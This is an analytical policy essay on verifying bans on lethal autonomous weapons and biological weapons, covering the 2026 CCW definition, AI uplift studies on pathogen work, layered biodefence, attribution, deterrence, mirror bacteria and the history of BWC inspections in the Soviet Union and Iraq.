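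They adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described the agreed definition as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. The definition, quoted in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), covers any combination of weapons and other technology that is capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target, with loss of life, without intervention by a human operator.

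The word "capable" matters for verification. In a United Nations transcript of the final day, the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, explained that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on what its designers intended. A drone with an autonomous mode therefore counts even if its owner always flies it by hand. But Gubrud and Altmann think inspectors can't check capability. Their scheme could support rules on how armies use such drones, but it couldn't show which drones fall under the definition.

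The chair's explanation also implies that a drone sent against a particular formation chosen by a commander falls outside the definition, while one told to find any target of a certain type falls inside. The two attacks could look identical from the ground, and only a record of the orders would distinguish them. EJIL: Talk! adds that in a network of sensors, computers and weapons, the parts that identify a target may change from one attack to the next, so it is not always possible to say beforehand which parts make up the weapon.

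The September text seems to provide for no international verification. The summary that in den Bosch gave at a meeting the following week covers the definition, the laws of war, human control, ways to reduce risks, and accountability, according to the United Nations' transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. France's delegate also listed "verification measures" among the contents, but software produced the transcript, so the phrase may be an error, and no other delegate described any such measures. Turkey put on record that it did not read the report as requiring anyone to share source code or training data.

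An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), left each state to check its own compliance. States were to review the legality of their own weapons, investigate their own incidents and, if they wished, exchange information about how they did so. The draft would have let them keep a few prohibited weapons for training and developing countermeasures. This exception is sensible for defence, but an inspector who found such a weapon would not necessarily have found a violation.

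Verification would need traceability, which roughly means being able to reconstruct afterwards how an attack came about. Ireland's delegate said that the chair's June draft had recognised this need, but that the recognition was lost in the final round of negotiations. Brazil, Mexico, Norway and Cuba also regretted that the report had weakened or dropped it. A duty to make attacks traceable would have given a later treaty a basis for requiring records like Gubrud and Altmann's. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) described the report as a sufficient basis for negotiations, though it didn't reflect all the progress made.

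The United States praised the definition and the passages on human judgement, but wanted several more years of expert work. It proposed voluntary exchanges about how states apply the laws of war, and called them a transparency measure. These might build some confidence, but each state would choose what to reveal. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm war does. It accepted that people should keep control but said each state should decide how, which would leave outside inspectors without a common standard.

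According to Løvold, the seven states leading the call for a binding protocol, including Austria and Brazil, proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft by the end of 2027. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, suggested 15 days in 2027 and another 15 in 2028. On 29 October, 163 countries voted in a UN General Assembly committee to urge the CCW to begin negotiations. Nine abstained, and the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against.

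The Red Cross wanted a binding protocol too, with bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects nobody can predict. It told the September meeting that both bans had broad support but had been dropped from the final text.

Switzerland, which presided over the November conference, called its compromise of two more years of drafting a "significant step forward", Jurist reported, while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty. Both have a point, since the experts now have to write an actual instrument and could put traceability back into it, but under the consensus rule, the states that let traceability drop in September will still have to agree.

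### The cluster munitions route

Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), as they did for cluster munitions, which scatter bomblets over a wide area. When CCW members could not agree on negotiations in 2006, Norway invited willing governments to separate talks. Those governments adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in 2008. More than a hundred states have joined it, but the United States, Russia and China have not.

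The convention has changed what its members do. By the end of 2023 they had destroyed all their declared stocks. Members report on their weapons and can ask for an inquiry into a suspected violation, but Gubrud and Altmann consider a non-governmental project, the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, to be the treaty's verification mechanism in practice. A treaty can therefore have useful monitoring without the great powers or a large inspectorate.

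The Convention on Cluster Munitions has done much less in the war in Ukraine, where the weapons have mattered most. Russia and Ukraine, neither of which is a member, have both used cluster munitions, and the United States began supplying them to Ukraine in 2023. The convention binds only its members, so a country that gives up the weapons gains no protection from a neighbour that has not joined. Lithuania left the convention in March 2025 because it wanted the option of using cluster munitions against a Russian attack.

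Monitoring would also be harder for autonomous weapons than for cluster munitions. Unexploded bomblets lie in fields for years, and anyone who photographs one has evidence of what fell there. A photograph of a wrecked drone usually can't show whether a person or the drone's software chose the target. Volunteers could still collect suspicious cases, but to confirm them they would need records that only the army holds.

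The United Nations resolution that 163 countries voted for called for negotiations within the CCW, so the vote doesn't show that they would join a separate treaty. South Africa, which supports a negotiating mandate, warned in September against moving the talks elsewhere, and India and South Korea opposed splitting them up. Singapore argued that a binding treaty would hardly be effective without the states best able to build and use the weapons. Turkey and Israel, both important makers of military drones, would probably stay out as well.

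Singapore's objection is strongest for countries that fear a major power and weaker for those whose likely enemy is another small state, because drones are cheap enough that many countries that might join could afford these weapons. A smaller group could also agree on stricter rules than the CCW allows, including a duty to keep sealed records, and test whether glass boxes work on real drones. Altmann suggests that states could begin before there is a treaty, with a trusted intermediary that holds the hashes and confirms on request that a recording is authentic.

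## Defence and deterrence against engineered pathogens

Sealed records help only when everyone knows an attack has happened. An engineered pathogen could spread from person to person for weeks before anyone suspected an attack, and it would still be spreading when defenders discovered it. How urgently defenders need to prepare depends on how many people could make such a weapon, and on whether AI is adding to that number.

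### The evidence on AI

Researchers use *uplift* to mean the help a person gets from AI beyond what books and the internet already offer. They measure it by comparing people who can use AI with people who can only search the internet. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues' report for Harvard's Belfer Center describes an early attempt by the research institute RAND, which found no significant difference between attack plans that people wrote with AI and without it. However, RAND used the models of late 2023, which were far weaker than today's.

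*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found a much larger effect on biology problems that people can solve at a computer. AI made novices roughly three and a half times as accurate, raising their accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues report them as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. AI gave no advantage on one set of virology questions, probably because everyone had received the key scientific paper. AI may therefore help novices largely by finding the right information.

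Laboratory work is harder to learn from a screen. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus. Four people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with five (6.6 percent) with only the internet. With so few successes, the trial could have missed a sizeable effect in either direction. The AI group tended to get further through the tasks. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

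Some people took this as evidence that novices were struggling because they lacked *tacit knowledge*, the skill that comes only from practice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went through the participants' AI conversations and notebooks and found that the AI's frequent wrong advice was another cause. In one task, 56 people with AI seemed to have chosen the right materials, but only 12 of them (21 percent) succeeded. Only 29 of the 56 had used a workable plan in the laboratory, so the success rate at the practical stage may have been as high as 41 percent. The people who planned well may also have been the most skilled, but the models of 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, and a new trial might well find more uplift.

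AI companies already treat the danger as real. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models judged that they could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. It concluded, less confidently, that they could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the public version of its latest model has strong biological safeguards, and organisations must apply for the less restricted version. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases of scientists using the company's chatbot for worrying research. Anthropic blocked them voluntarily, and Gounder points out that no legal safeguards back such decisions. Other developers may do less. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues cite an estimate that only 3 percent of specialised biological AI models have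 any safeguards.

### Practical barriers and motive

Sherwood-Randall and colleagues conclude that abilities once confined to state programmes are spreading to many more people. They expect groups with some scientific training to gain most in the near term. They think the main risk with skilled individuals and small cells is that AI will help them find information and solve problems. Their example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. The cult had also tried and failed to make biological weapons. They think it failed because it lacked knowledge that today's AI could plausibly have provided.

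Specialists who met at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in March 2026 were less worried about individuals and small groups, according to *Biosecurity 2026* (Buchanan, Graham and colleagues, 2026). They thought a usable weapon would probably remain too difficult for such groups to make, because producing a microbe is only one of several hard problems. None of the uplift trials measured the others. The workshop predated Anthropic's summer and autumn models, but better advice from AI doesn't remove every practical obstacle.

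Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, reply that the simplest kinds of misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so counting on inexperience is risky. Automation may lower the barrier further. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, describes a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn plain-language requests into experiments. People still had to build it, keep it supplied and deal with some breakdowns, and Turner notes that the work doesn't show novices could do anything dangerous there.

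The workshop's doubts about motive are harder to answer. Terrorists usually want a dramatic attack that everyone knows is theirs, whereas an outbreak develops slowly and may look natural. Some apocalyptic groups are an exception because they want mass death for its own sake, but the participants thought apocalyptic groups were too few and too small to develop biological weapons. AI doesn't give ordinary terrorists a new reason to use disease, but it may reduce the number of skilled people an apocalyptic group needs.

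States already have people with the skills to make biological weapons. The participants thought that Russia and North Korea probably hold significant stockpiles of these weapons, and that North Korea probably intends to use them in a large war. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues worry less about AI giving states information than about it helping them design pathogens. If AI made a pathogen easier to control and harder to trace, governments would have two fewer reasons not to use it.

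### The layers of defence

The earliest chance to stop an attack is when somebody orders DNA. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each request with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. *Biodefense Blind Spot* (Nabi, 2026) criticises the American system because screening is voluntary for most of the market and companies have no shared way to report suspicious orders. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, signed an open letter in June 2026 supporting a legal requirement to screen orders, and Sherwood-Randall and colleagues were still calling for one in August.

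Lists of known dangerous sequences work poorly against sequences that nobody has seen before. In October 2025, researchers published a test of 76,000 computer designs for altered versions of 72 harmful proteins. Some screening programs missed every altered version of certain proteins. Updated programs caught 97 percent of the designs, which still leaves more than 2,000. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) describes the redesigned proteins as still functional, but the test only measured whether software caught the designs, which may not work when someone makes them. The proteins were also toxins and similar proteins, which don't spread from person to person. The result shows a weakness in screening, but it doesn't show that anyone could use that weakness to start an epidemic. A state that makes its own DNA avoids commercial screening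 altogether.

If prevention fails, early detection matters because an outbreak grows exponentially. Suppose infections double every three days. In 30 days they double ten times, increasing about a thousandfold, so a system that detects the outbreak 30 days earlier would find about 100 infections instead of 100,000. Detecting it one week earlier would reduce the number about fivefold.

Most surveillance systems look for known diseases. A newer method, *metagenomic sequencing*, reads all the genetic material in a sample, such as city sewage, so it can detect unfamiliar pathogens too. This partly answers Nabi's objection that surveillance designed for natural diseases would miss an engineered one. A project called the Nucleic Acid Observatory is expanding use of the method, but the United States has not adopted it nationally. In 2025 the federal government withdrew $11.4 billion from state and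 local public health, though a court ordered it to restore some of the money. Early detection also helps only if officials act on it quickly, and the Livermore participants said that officials often don't know what to do with the data or whose job it is to act.

Protective equipment and clean air can slow a disease before anyone has identified it. Masks filter the air people breathe, while ventilation, filters and some kinds of ultraviolet light reduce the amount of live virus in a room. If each infected person infects three others, one measure that cuts transmission by 50 percent and another that cuts the remainder by 40 percent would lower that number to 3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.9.

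| Measures in use | People each case infects | New cases in the fifth round, starting from 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 24,300 |
| Only the 40 percent measure | 1.8 | about 1,890 |
| Only the 50 percent measure | 1.5 | about 760 |
| Both | 0.9 | about 59 |

The outbreak shrinks only if both measures are used, and even then the original 100 cases would lead to about 900 more before it died out. The margin is small, because if people became careless and the second measure cut transmission by only 30 percent, each case would infect 1.05 others and the outbreak would grow again. The calculation assumes that the two measures work independently, and neither would do much against a disease that spreads through food or water.

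Like nets against drones, these measures work without anyone knowing exactly what is coming, but they have to be in place beforehand. A factory can't supply a whole country with good masks in the first week of an epidemic, and refitting buildings takes years.

Vaccines and drugs protect people better than masks and clean air do, but they take time to develop. During the COVID-19 pandemic, one vaccine was ready for human trials in just over a month, and the whole process up to approval took about 11 months instead of the usual ten years or more. In 2022 the US government set a target of producing a vaccine within 100 days. Even then, a vaccine would arrive too late to stop a fast outbreak by itself. If infections doubled every three days and nothing slowed the spread, one infection would in theory become more than ten billion in 100 days, which is more than the world's population. Masks and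 clean air slow the spread and so give vaccine makers the time they need.

Nabi warns that an attacker might also design a pathogen to resist existing vaccines and drugs. Countries can prepare by developing methods that scientists can adapt quickly, such as the mRNA technology behind some COVID-19 vaccines. They also need people to accept new vaccines, and the Livermore participants named distrust of vaccines as a serious weakness in the United States.

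Recovery is the last layer, and it includes keeping hospitals, food supplies and essential services working. COVID-19 killed at least seven million people by official counts, and the International Monetary Fund put the lost output at about $13.8 trillion through 2024. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues propose a reserve of biotechnology companies that the government could call on in an emergency, modelled on its arrangement to borrow aircraft from airlines. They also want the United States to depend less on China for medicines. Recovery matters especially for attacks on farming, because masks and vaccines for people don't protect crops. The Livermore participants considered such attacks the main traditional purpose of state biological programmes.

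### Tracing an outbreak to its source

Investigators have to establish whether an outbreak was natural, accidental or deliberate, and then who was responsible. They need early samples of the pathogen, reference material to compare them with, and a clear account of how the outbreak spread.

Genetic engineering often leaves traces. Laboratories have their own habits, such as which standard pieces of DNA they prefer and how they join them, and a computer trained on many examples can learn to recognise these habits. The US intelligence community's research agency created a programme called Finding Engineering-Linked Indicators (FELIX) to detect such traces and match them to laboratories. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues say the programme has shown that the idea works but has not become a service that investigators can rely on. They want Congress to fund the work of turning it into one, along with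 a national library of laboratories' genetic signatures.

The best-known accuracy figure comes from a 2020 competition, in which a machine-learning system named the right laboratory 81.9 percent of the time. It was tested on *plasmids*, small rings of DNA that scientists use in everyday research. Such a system can identify only the laboratories in its training data, which leaves out most of those that handle dangerous pathogens. Covering them would require 10 to 100 times as much data, and secret weapons laboratories would presumably not contribute any.

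Even 81.9 percent accuracy would be far too low to justify retaliation, since almost one accusation in five would name the wrong laboratory, but it is good enough to tell investigators where to look first. Tests for whether a pathogen was engineered have a similar problem with false positives, because deliberate attacks are so rare. A test that wrongly flagged 1 percent of natural pathogens would produce ten false alarms in a thousand natural outbreaks, quite possibly with no real attack to detect. It would also miss an attack that used an unaltered natural microbe.

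Past investigations were slow. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory at Sverdlovsk and killed at least 64 people, but the study that settled the cause was not published until 1994. American investigators took seven years to name the person they held responsible for the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. The origin of COVID-19 is still disputed. Better genetics would not have solved all these cases, because governments can withhold samples. Investigators who want to preserve evidence may also clash with doctors who need the same samples to save lives.

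AI could make attribution easier or harder. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense wants developers of biological design tools to build in markers that would reveal where a sequence came from. But Sherwood-Randall and colleagues acknowledge that new AI techniques might also let attackers hide the traces that identify a laboratory. For now, attribution is a partial deterrent at best. It may worry a government that has a lot to lose from exposure years later, but it offers little basis for a quick response.

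### Whether strong defences can deter

Deterrence by punishment depends on attribution, so some experts would rely on denial instead. Christine Parthemore and Andy Weber, a former Pentagon official responsible for biological defence, argued in *A Deterrence by Denial Strategy for Addressing Biological Weapons* (2021) that fast sequencing, tests, protective equipment and new vaccines could make a large attack futile. As a precedent, they cited a series of exercises that the United States and South Korea held between 2011 and 2015, partly to make North Korea doubt that a biological attack was worthwhile. They also wanted the United States to stop using nuclear weapons to deter biological attacks, because they considered this risky and less likely to work than good defences.

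Parthemore and Weber's argument is strongest where a defence already exists. Anthrax is deadly but doesn't spread between people, so a country with enough antibiotics, vaccines and protective equipment can greatly reduce the harm. The argument is weaker for a new and contagious disease. In their own example, Covid-19, the United States had much of the technology it needed in 2020, yet more than 650,000 Americans had died by the time they wrote. An enemy would judge American defences by that result as well as by the exercises.

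*Disincentivizing Bioweapons* (Paxton, 2024) summarises Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument that biological defences are generally poor, and that a government which relies on them for deterrence may encourage states and terrorists to seek biological weapons. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would put more emphasis on how much the weapons cost and how little their owners gain. Her argument is a good objection to boasting about defences that don't work, but not to improving them.

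In *Deterrence in the Age of Weaponizable Biotechnology*, the political scientist Yelena Biberman rejects deterrence almost entirely. She argues that engineered weapons could take countless forms, so defenders can't prepare a countermeasure for each. An attack might have no visible beginning, and investigators might never identify the attacker. She concludes that if neither denial nor punishment works, states have to cooperate far more closely than they ever have, under a stronger Biological Weapons Convention with formal verification.

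Clean air, masks and metagenomic sequencing work against many diseases. Where each defence works against only one, Biberman is right that attackers benefit from having many pathogens to choose from. A weapon also cannot easily stay hidden and still do what its owner wants. A disease that disables an army will fill its hospitals, and a government that wants to extract concessions has to tell its victim who is responsible. The worst case for the defender is an attacker who wants only to weaken an enemy and can wait. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues imagine a disease that would suit such an attacker, with few symptoms for the first six months, though they describe it as demanding even for a state and note that it could spread back to the attacker.

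Biberman's case for diplomacy is also hard to reconcile with her account of the threat. If nobody can detect these weapons or trace them after an attack, inspectors will have trouble finding them in a laboratory beforehand. She herself notes that biological programmes are harder to monitor than nuclear ones. Cooperation could still help in other ways, such as shared surveillance and rules for risky research. She cites a finding that only one of the 27 countries with maximum-security laboratories had effective oversight of dual-use research. But that kind of cooperation would also strengthen defences, which weakens her claim that diplomacy is the only option left.

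In *Defining the Palette of Biodeterrence*, DiEuliis and Giordano (2026) agree that denial alone is not enough, partly because it works only after an attack has begun. They would add sanctions, export controls and intelligence operations to disrupt an enemy's programme and shrink it over time. This approach fits states and larger organisations, which need equipment and staff. It requires good intelligence about programmes that look like ordinary research, and DiEuliis and Giordano accept that it may drive such programmes further underground or hold back useful science.

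Sherwood-Randall and colleagues propose the broadest approach, deterrence by resilience, which combines prevention, detection, attribution, response and recovery. They think international limits on AI-enabled biotechnology are worth pursuing but advise scepticism about whether they will work. The great strength of their proposal is that nearly all of it would also help in a natural pandemic, so the money isn't wasted if no attack comes. The Livermore participants similarly thought good public health reduces what an enemy could gain, but they warned that people may trust health services less if the security services run them.

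The evidence that resilience deters anyone is much weaker. Resilience can deter only attackers who notice it and care about it, and an apocalyptic group might settle for a smaller disaster or attack a poorer country. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues also show that the United States is far from having the system they recommend. They therefore make a better case for building defences than for expecting those defences to deter attacks.

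Like missile defences, a secret vaccine programme can alarm other countries because it may look like preparation for an attack. Air filters and sewage monitoring raise less suspicion because they work against almost any pathogen and a government has little reason to hide them.

### The puzzle of non-use

There have been few biological attacks, which is odd if biological weapons are so hard to deter. A study that Paxton cites found that 23 countries had, or probably had, a biological weapons programme at some time between 1915 and 2015. Some used disease as a weapon, including Germany, which infected Allied horses and mules during the First World War. But attacks since the Second World War have been very rare, and according to the Livermore summary, their near total absence "has no good explanation".

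The summary is inconsistent about one possible explanation. It states that technical barriers "seem low", but the panel on terrorism thought they were too high for individuals and small groups. Both may be true if the barriers are low for states and high for everyone else. The puzzle would then mostly concern states, because terrorists either can't make the weapons or prefer explosives.

States have several reasons not to use biological weapons. According to Biberman, when President Nixon renounced them in 1969, he thought they were of little use on the battlefield and unreliable as a deterrent. A contagious disease may also spread to the attacker's own people. Emma Curran and Nir Eyal, in an essay that Paxton introduces, argue that the most contagious pathogens are too uncontrollable to be useful even as a threat. The Livermore participants also suggested that armies had never worked out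 how to include such weapons in their plans, or feared a massive escalation. Others believe that most people's revulsion at spreading disease restrains governments too. Some attacks may have passed for natural outbreaks, though a successful large one would have been hard to miss.

The long record of restraint is reassuring only as long as its causes last, and AI would affect each possible cause differently. If technical difficulty has held attackers back, better AI advice is dangerous. If states have mainly feared that a disease would spread back to them, the danger is tools that make pathogens easier to control. If revulsion has been the main restraint, AI may change little, and the false accusations of biological warfare that Russia and China have spread could do more harm than AI by making such weapons seem normal.

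### Mirror bacteria

In *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life* (2024), Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists, some of whom had hoped to make mirror cells themselves, doubted that any countermeasure against mirror bacteria would be adequate. They therefore called on scientists not to make such bacteria and on funders not to pay for the work. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, but life uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would use the opposite forms. The scientists warned that immune systems might fail to recognise it and that its natural enemies might be unable to stop it, in which case it could infect people, animals and plants over much of the world.

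Scientists discussed the warning at conferences in Paris and Manchester in 2025. At a meeting in Livermore in March 2026, some participants argued for prohibiting mirror bacteria and thought the rules on smallpox research could offer lessons. These calls for restraint are not binding, but restraint should be easier here than with most weapons, because no army would have to give up anything it owns and a government that released a mirror bacterium could hardly expect to protect its own farms and forests from it.

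There may be less time to agree on rules than the scientists who issued the warning expected. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues note that in July 2026, researchers at the University of Minnesota reported a synthetic cell that could grow, copy its genome and divide. The cell was made of ordinary molecules, but building a mirror cell from scratch would require solving many of the same problems.

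## Verifying the ban on biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) already bans mirror bacteria as weapons. Its members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire microbes or toxins of types or in amounts that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", or equipment designed to use such agents in war. Richard Guthrie, who writes reports on the convention's meetings, explains in *The BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026) that under this rule, the *general purpose criterion*, everything relevant is forbidden unless its owner holds it for a permitted purpose. The ban therefore covers pathogens that nobody has discovered or designed yet.

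Violations are hard to recognise because the ban allows work for protective purposes and much of biology is dual use. Protective purposes include defence against a biological attack, and scientists assessing how bad an attack could be may study how an enemy would carry one out. A plant's large size is a clue, but vaccine factories also have good reasons to own large vessels. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, reports that this overlap has led some specialists to think true verification may be impossible.

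American biodefence shows how hard it can be to distinguish defensive work from offensive work. In September 2001 the New York Times revealed that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet biological bomblet, and that the Pentagon had assembled a small production plant from commercial equipment. Neither project used real weapons agents, and officials called both defensive because they showed what an enemy might do. If American officials had found the same projects in Iran, they would probably have called them violations of the ban.

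The convention gives its members few ways to settle such doubts. They exchange voluntary annual reports, known as confidence-building measures, and can ask one another for explanations. They can also complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. Russia filed a complaint in 2022, accusing the United States of military biological work in Ukraine. It offered no convincing evidence, and only China joined it in voting for an inquiry.

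### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union helped to negotiate the convention and then built the largest known biological weapons programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, an organisation that looked like part of the civilian drug industry and worked alongside secret military institutes. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, put the programme's total staff at about 60,000. Some of its factories made ordinary products in peacetime but were kept ready to make weapons in a crisis.

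Western governments were suspicious but had no right to inspect Soviet sites. After the anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk in 1979, the United States asked for an explanation, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Some eminent American scientists found this plausible for much of the 1980s. The breakthrough came in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and gave an insider's account of the programme.

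In January 1991 an American and British team visited four Biopreparat sites. They saw equipment that made little sense for vaccine research, but their hosts kept them out of some rooms and had an innocent explanation for everything else. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. Russia, Britain and the United States then agreed to visit one another's sites, but Russia never opened its military laboratories, and the visits gradually stopped.

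Declarations and random visits could have brought inspectors to Biopreparat's main institutes, which existed openly under civilian names. But the 1991 visit suggests that inspectors would have left with suspicions and no proof. To find proof, they would have needed to read records, take samples, question staff without minders and return when the answers didn't fit. They would also have needed access to the military sites, which Moscow would never have declared.

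Even proof of a violation might not have been enough to stop the Soviet biological weapons programme. When the Soviet defector Vladimir Pasechnik described the programme, Britain and the United States raised it with Mikhail Gorbachev in private, because they wanted his reforms and other arms treaties to succeed. The programme continued for a while afterwards. Better inspections would at least have made it harder for governments to keep the violation quiet.

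Routine inspections would probably still have been worthwhile, because a state that expects inspectors has to build smaller plants, disguise them better and trust more people with the cover story. This argument is somewhat weaker if AI and automation allow a modern programme to do with a few hundred people what took the Soviet Union tens of thousands.

### What inspectors found in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave its inspectors in Iraq powers that no treaty has matched. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) could go anywhere at short notice, take samples, seize documents, interview scientists and fly over the country. Sanctions would stay in place until Iraq cooperated, and American aircraft were nearby.

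Exposing Iraq's biological programme still took four years. In August 1991 Iraq admitted only to some defensive research. Inspectors visited the programme's main production plant, Al Hakam, that autumn, and Iraqi officials told them it was for making animal feed. Some features, including its isolation and heavy security, were odd for an animal feed plant, but nothing inside proved the officials wrong.

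UNSCOM finally exposed Iraq's biological weapons programme by asking foreign suppliers what they had sold to the country. It learned that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of nutrients for growing microbes in 1988, although its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year. Iraq couldn't explain where the rest had gone, and on 1 July 1995 it admitted that it had produced biological agents for weapons. After Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in August, Iraq admitted that it had also filled bombs and missile warheads. Coe and Vaynman attribute the disclosure solely to the defection, which gives the inspectors too little credit, because they had obtained the central admission five weeks earlier.

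UNSCOM blew up Al Hakam in 1996 but could never show that nothing else remained. Iraq claimed to have destroyed its weapons secretly in 1991 but had few records to prove it. Many governments took the missing records as a sign of hidden stocks, and the United States and Britain used them to justify the invasion of 2003. After the invasion, American investigators searched the country and found no biological weapons.

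Iraq is thus evidence for both sides. Inspectors with enough power, time and outside information did uncover a programme that Iraq had disguised well. But they were working in a defeated country, and no major power would accept the same treatment. They were also much better at finding what Iraq had made than at confirming that it was gone, and in 2003 the failure to confirm this had the worse consequences.

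### The protocol of 1995 to 2001

While UNSCOM was at work, the convention's members were trying to design inspections they would accept for themselves. They began in 1991 with a technical study known as VEREX, in which government experts examined 21 possible measures, including satellite pictures, surveys of scientific papers, interviews, sampling and permanent on-site monitors. The experts reported in 1993 that no single measure could settle whether a country was complying, but that some combinations could give useful information. A 1994 conference set up an Ad Hoc Group, which began negotiating a binding protocol the following year.

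By the spring of 2001 the group's chair, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had produced a compromise text of about 200 pages, with three main parts.

Each country would have made yearly *declarations* of its biodefence work, its highest-security laboratories, its vaccine plants and certain other sites that handled dangerous microbes. A new international organisation would then have sent staff on up to 120 *visits* a year worldwide to declared sites, many of them chosen at random. The host country would have had advance notice and could have decided how much the visitors saw. The visitors would have checked that declarations were believable and helped to resolve anything unclear in them.

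A member with a serious suspicion could have requested an *investigation*, either of the suspected use of a biological weapon or of a particular building, declared or not. Inspectors would have needed a majority vote of the organisation's executive council before entering a building. The host could still have covered sensitive equipment or offered another way to address the suspicion.

In July 2001 the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, told the group that the United States would not support the draft protocol and that redrafting could not fix it. He gave three main reasons. The measures would not catch violators, who could use small undeclared sites or pass their work off as legitimate. They would put biodefence secrets and the drug industry's commercial secrets at risk. The protocol might also weaken export controls, since some countries wanted it to guarantee them access to biotechnology.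 That December the United States also tried to end the group's mandate, and the conference adjourned for a year.

Supporters of the protocol replied that it was meant to make cheating riskier and more expensive, and that nobody had promised certain detection. A state with something to hide would have had to lie in its declarations, receive visitors and worry about an investigation. Supporters also thought the danger to secrets was manageable. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention already worked in commercial plants, and practice visits that Britain and other governments ran in the 1990s suggested that drug companies could show enough without giving away their processes. Critics of the American decision added that the United States had pressed for looser declarations and a vote before investigations, then complained that the result was weak.

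Both sides had reasonable arguments. If the protocol had applied to the Soviet programme, it would probably have opened Biopreparat's institutes to visitors, but they could have seen less than the 1991 team did. Inspectors could not have reached the secret military sites without good intelligence and enough votes. But the American argument did not fully support Mahley's position. If the text was too weak to catch cheats, the United States could have asked for stronger inspections. It did not want those either, because they would have exposed more of its own work. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security describes that position well.

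### When most suspects are innocent

The objection about false alarms is easier to judge with numbers. Suppose 1 percent of 2,000 sites are cheating. Inspectors flag 90 percent of the cheating sites as suspicious, but also 5 percent of the honest ones, perhaps because a plant has more capacity than it seems to need or its records are disorganised.

The inspectors would flag 18 of the 20 cheating sites and 99 of the 1,980 honest ones. About 15 percent of the 117 flagged sites would be cheating, so a government that treated every flag as proof would usually be wrong.

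The table shows what would improve matters.

| Change to the example | Sites cheating | Cheats flagged | Honest sites flagged | Flagged sites that are cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 90% | 5% | 15% |
| Inspectors never miss a cheat | 1% | 100% | 5% | 17% |
| Inspectors make fewer false alarms | 1% | 90% | 1% | 48% |
| Inspectors go only to sites already under suspicion | 20% | 90% | 5% | 82% |

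Detecting every violation helps little, because false alarms still far outnumber real ones. Inspectors who know enough biotechnology to recognise harmless anomalies help much more. Good intelligence before the visit helps most, which fits the experience in Iraq, where UNSCOM learned what to ask from suppliers' records.

A second visit could also raise the share of flagged sites that are actually cheating. If it were as accurate as the first and independent of it, about 77 percent of the sites flagged twice would be cheating. In practice the visits would not be independent, since an honest plant with an oversized vessel would look just as odd the second time. The second team would have to check something different, such as the plant's sales.

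Inspections would still be useful in this example. Of the 1,883 sites that passed, only two would be cheating, so passing would cut the chance that a site was cheating from 1 percent to about 0.1 percent. Honest governments could find that valuable. But the example does mean that a flag should start an inquiry, and that a treaty needs a calm way to conduct one.

### The working group since 2022

The failure of 2001 kept verification off the agenda for two decades. In 2022 the convention's members set up a working group to recommend ways to strengthen the treaty, including "possible legally-binding measures". The group covers seven subjects, including compliance and verification, and decides everything by consensus. Members had hoped it would finish before the end of 2025.

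Progress has been slow. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, a single state objected in December 2024 to the chair's proposal for a special conference to create two new bodies, one to review science and the other to help members cooperate. A year later the group again failed to finish its work, as CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) recorded, and members gave it more time.

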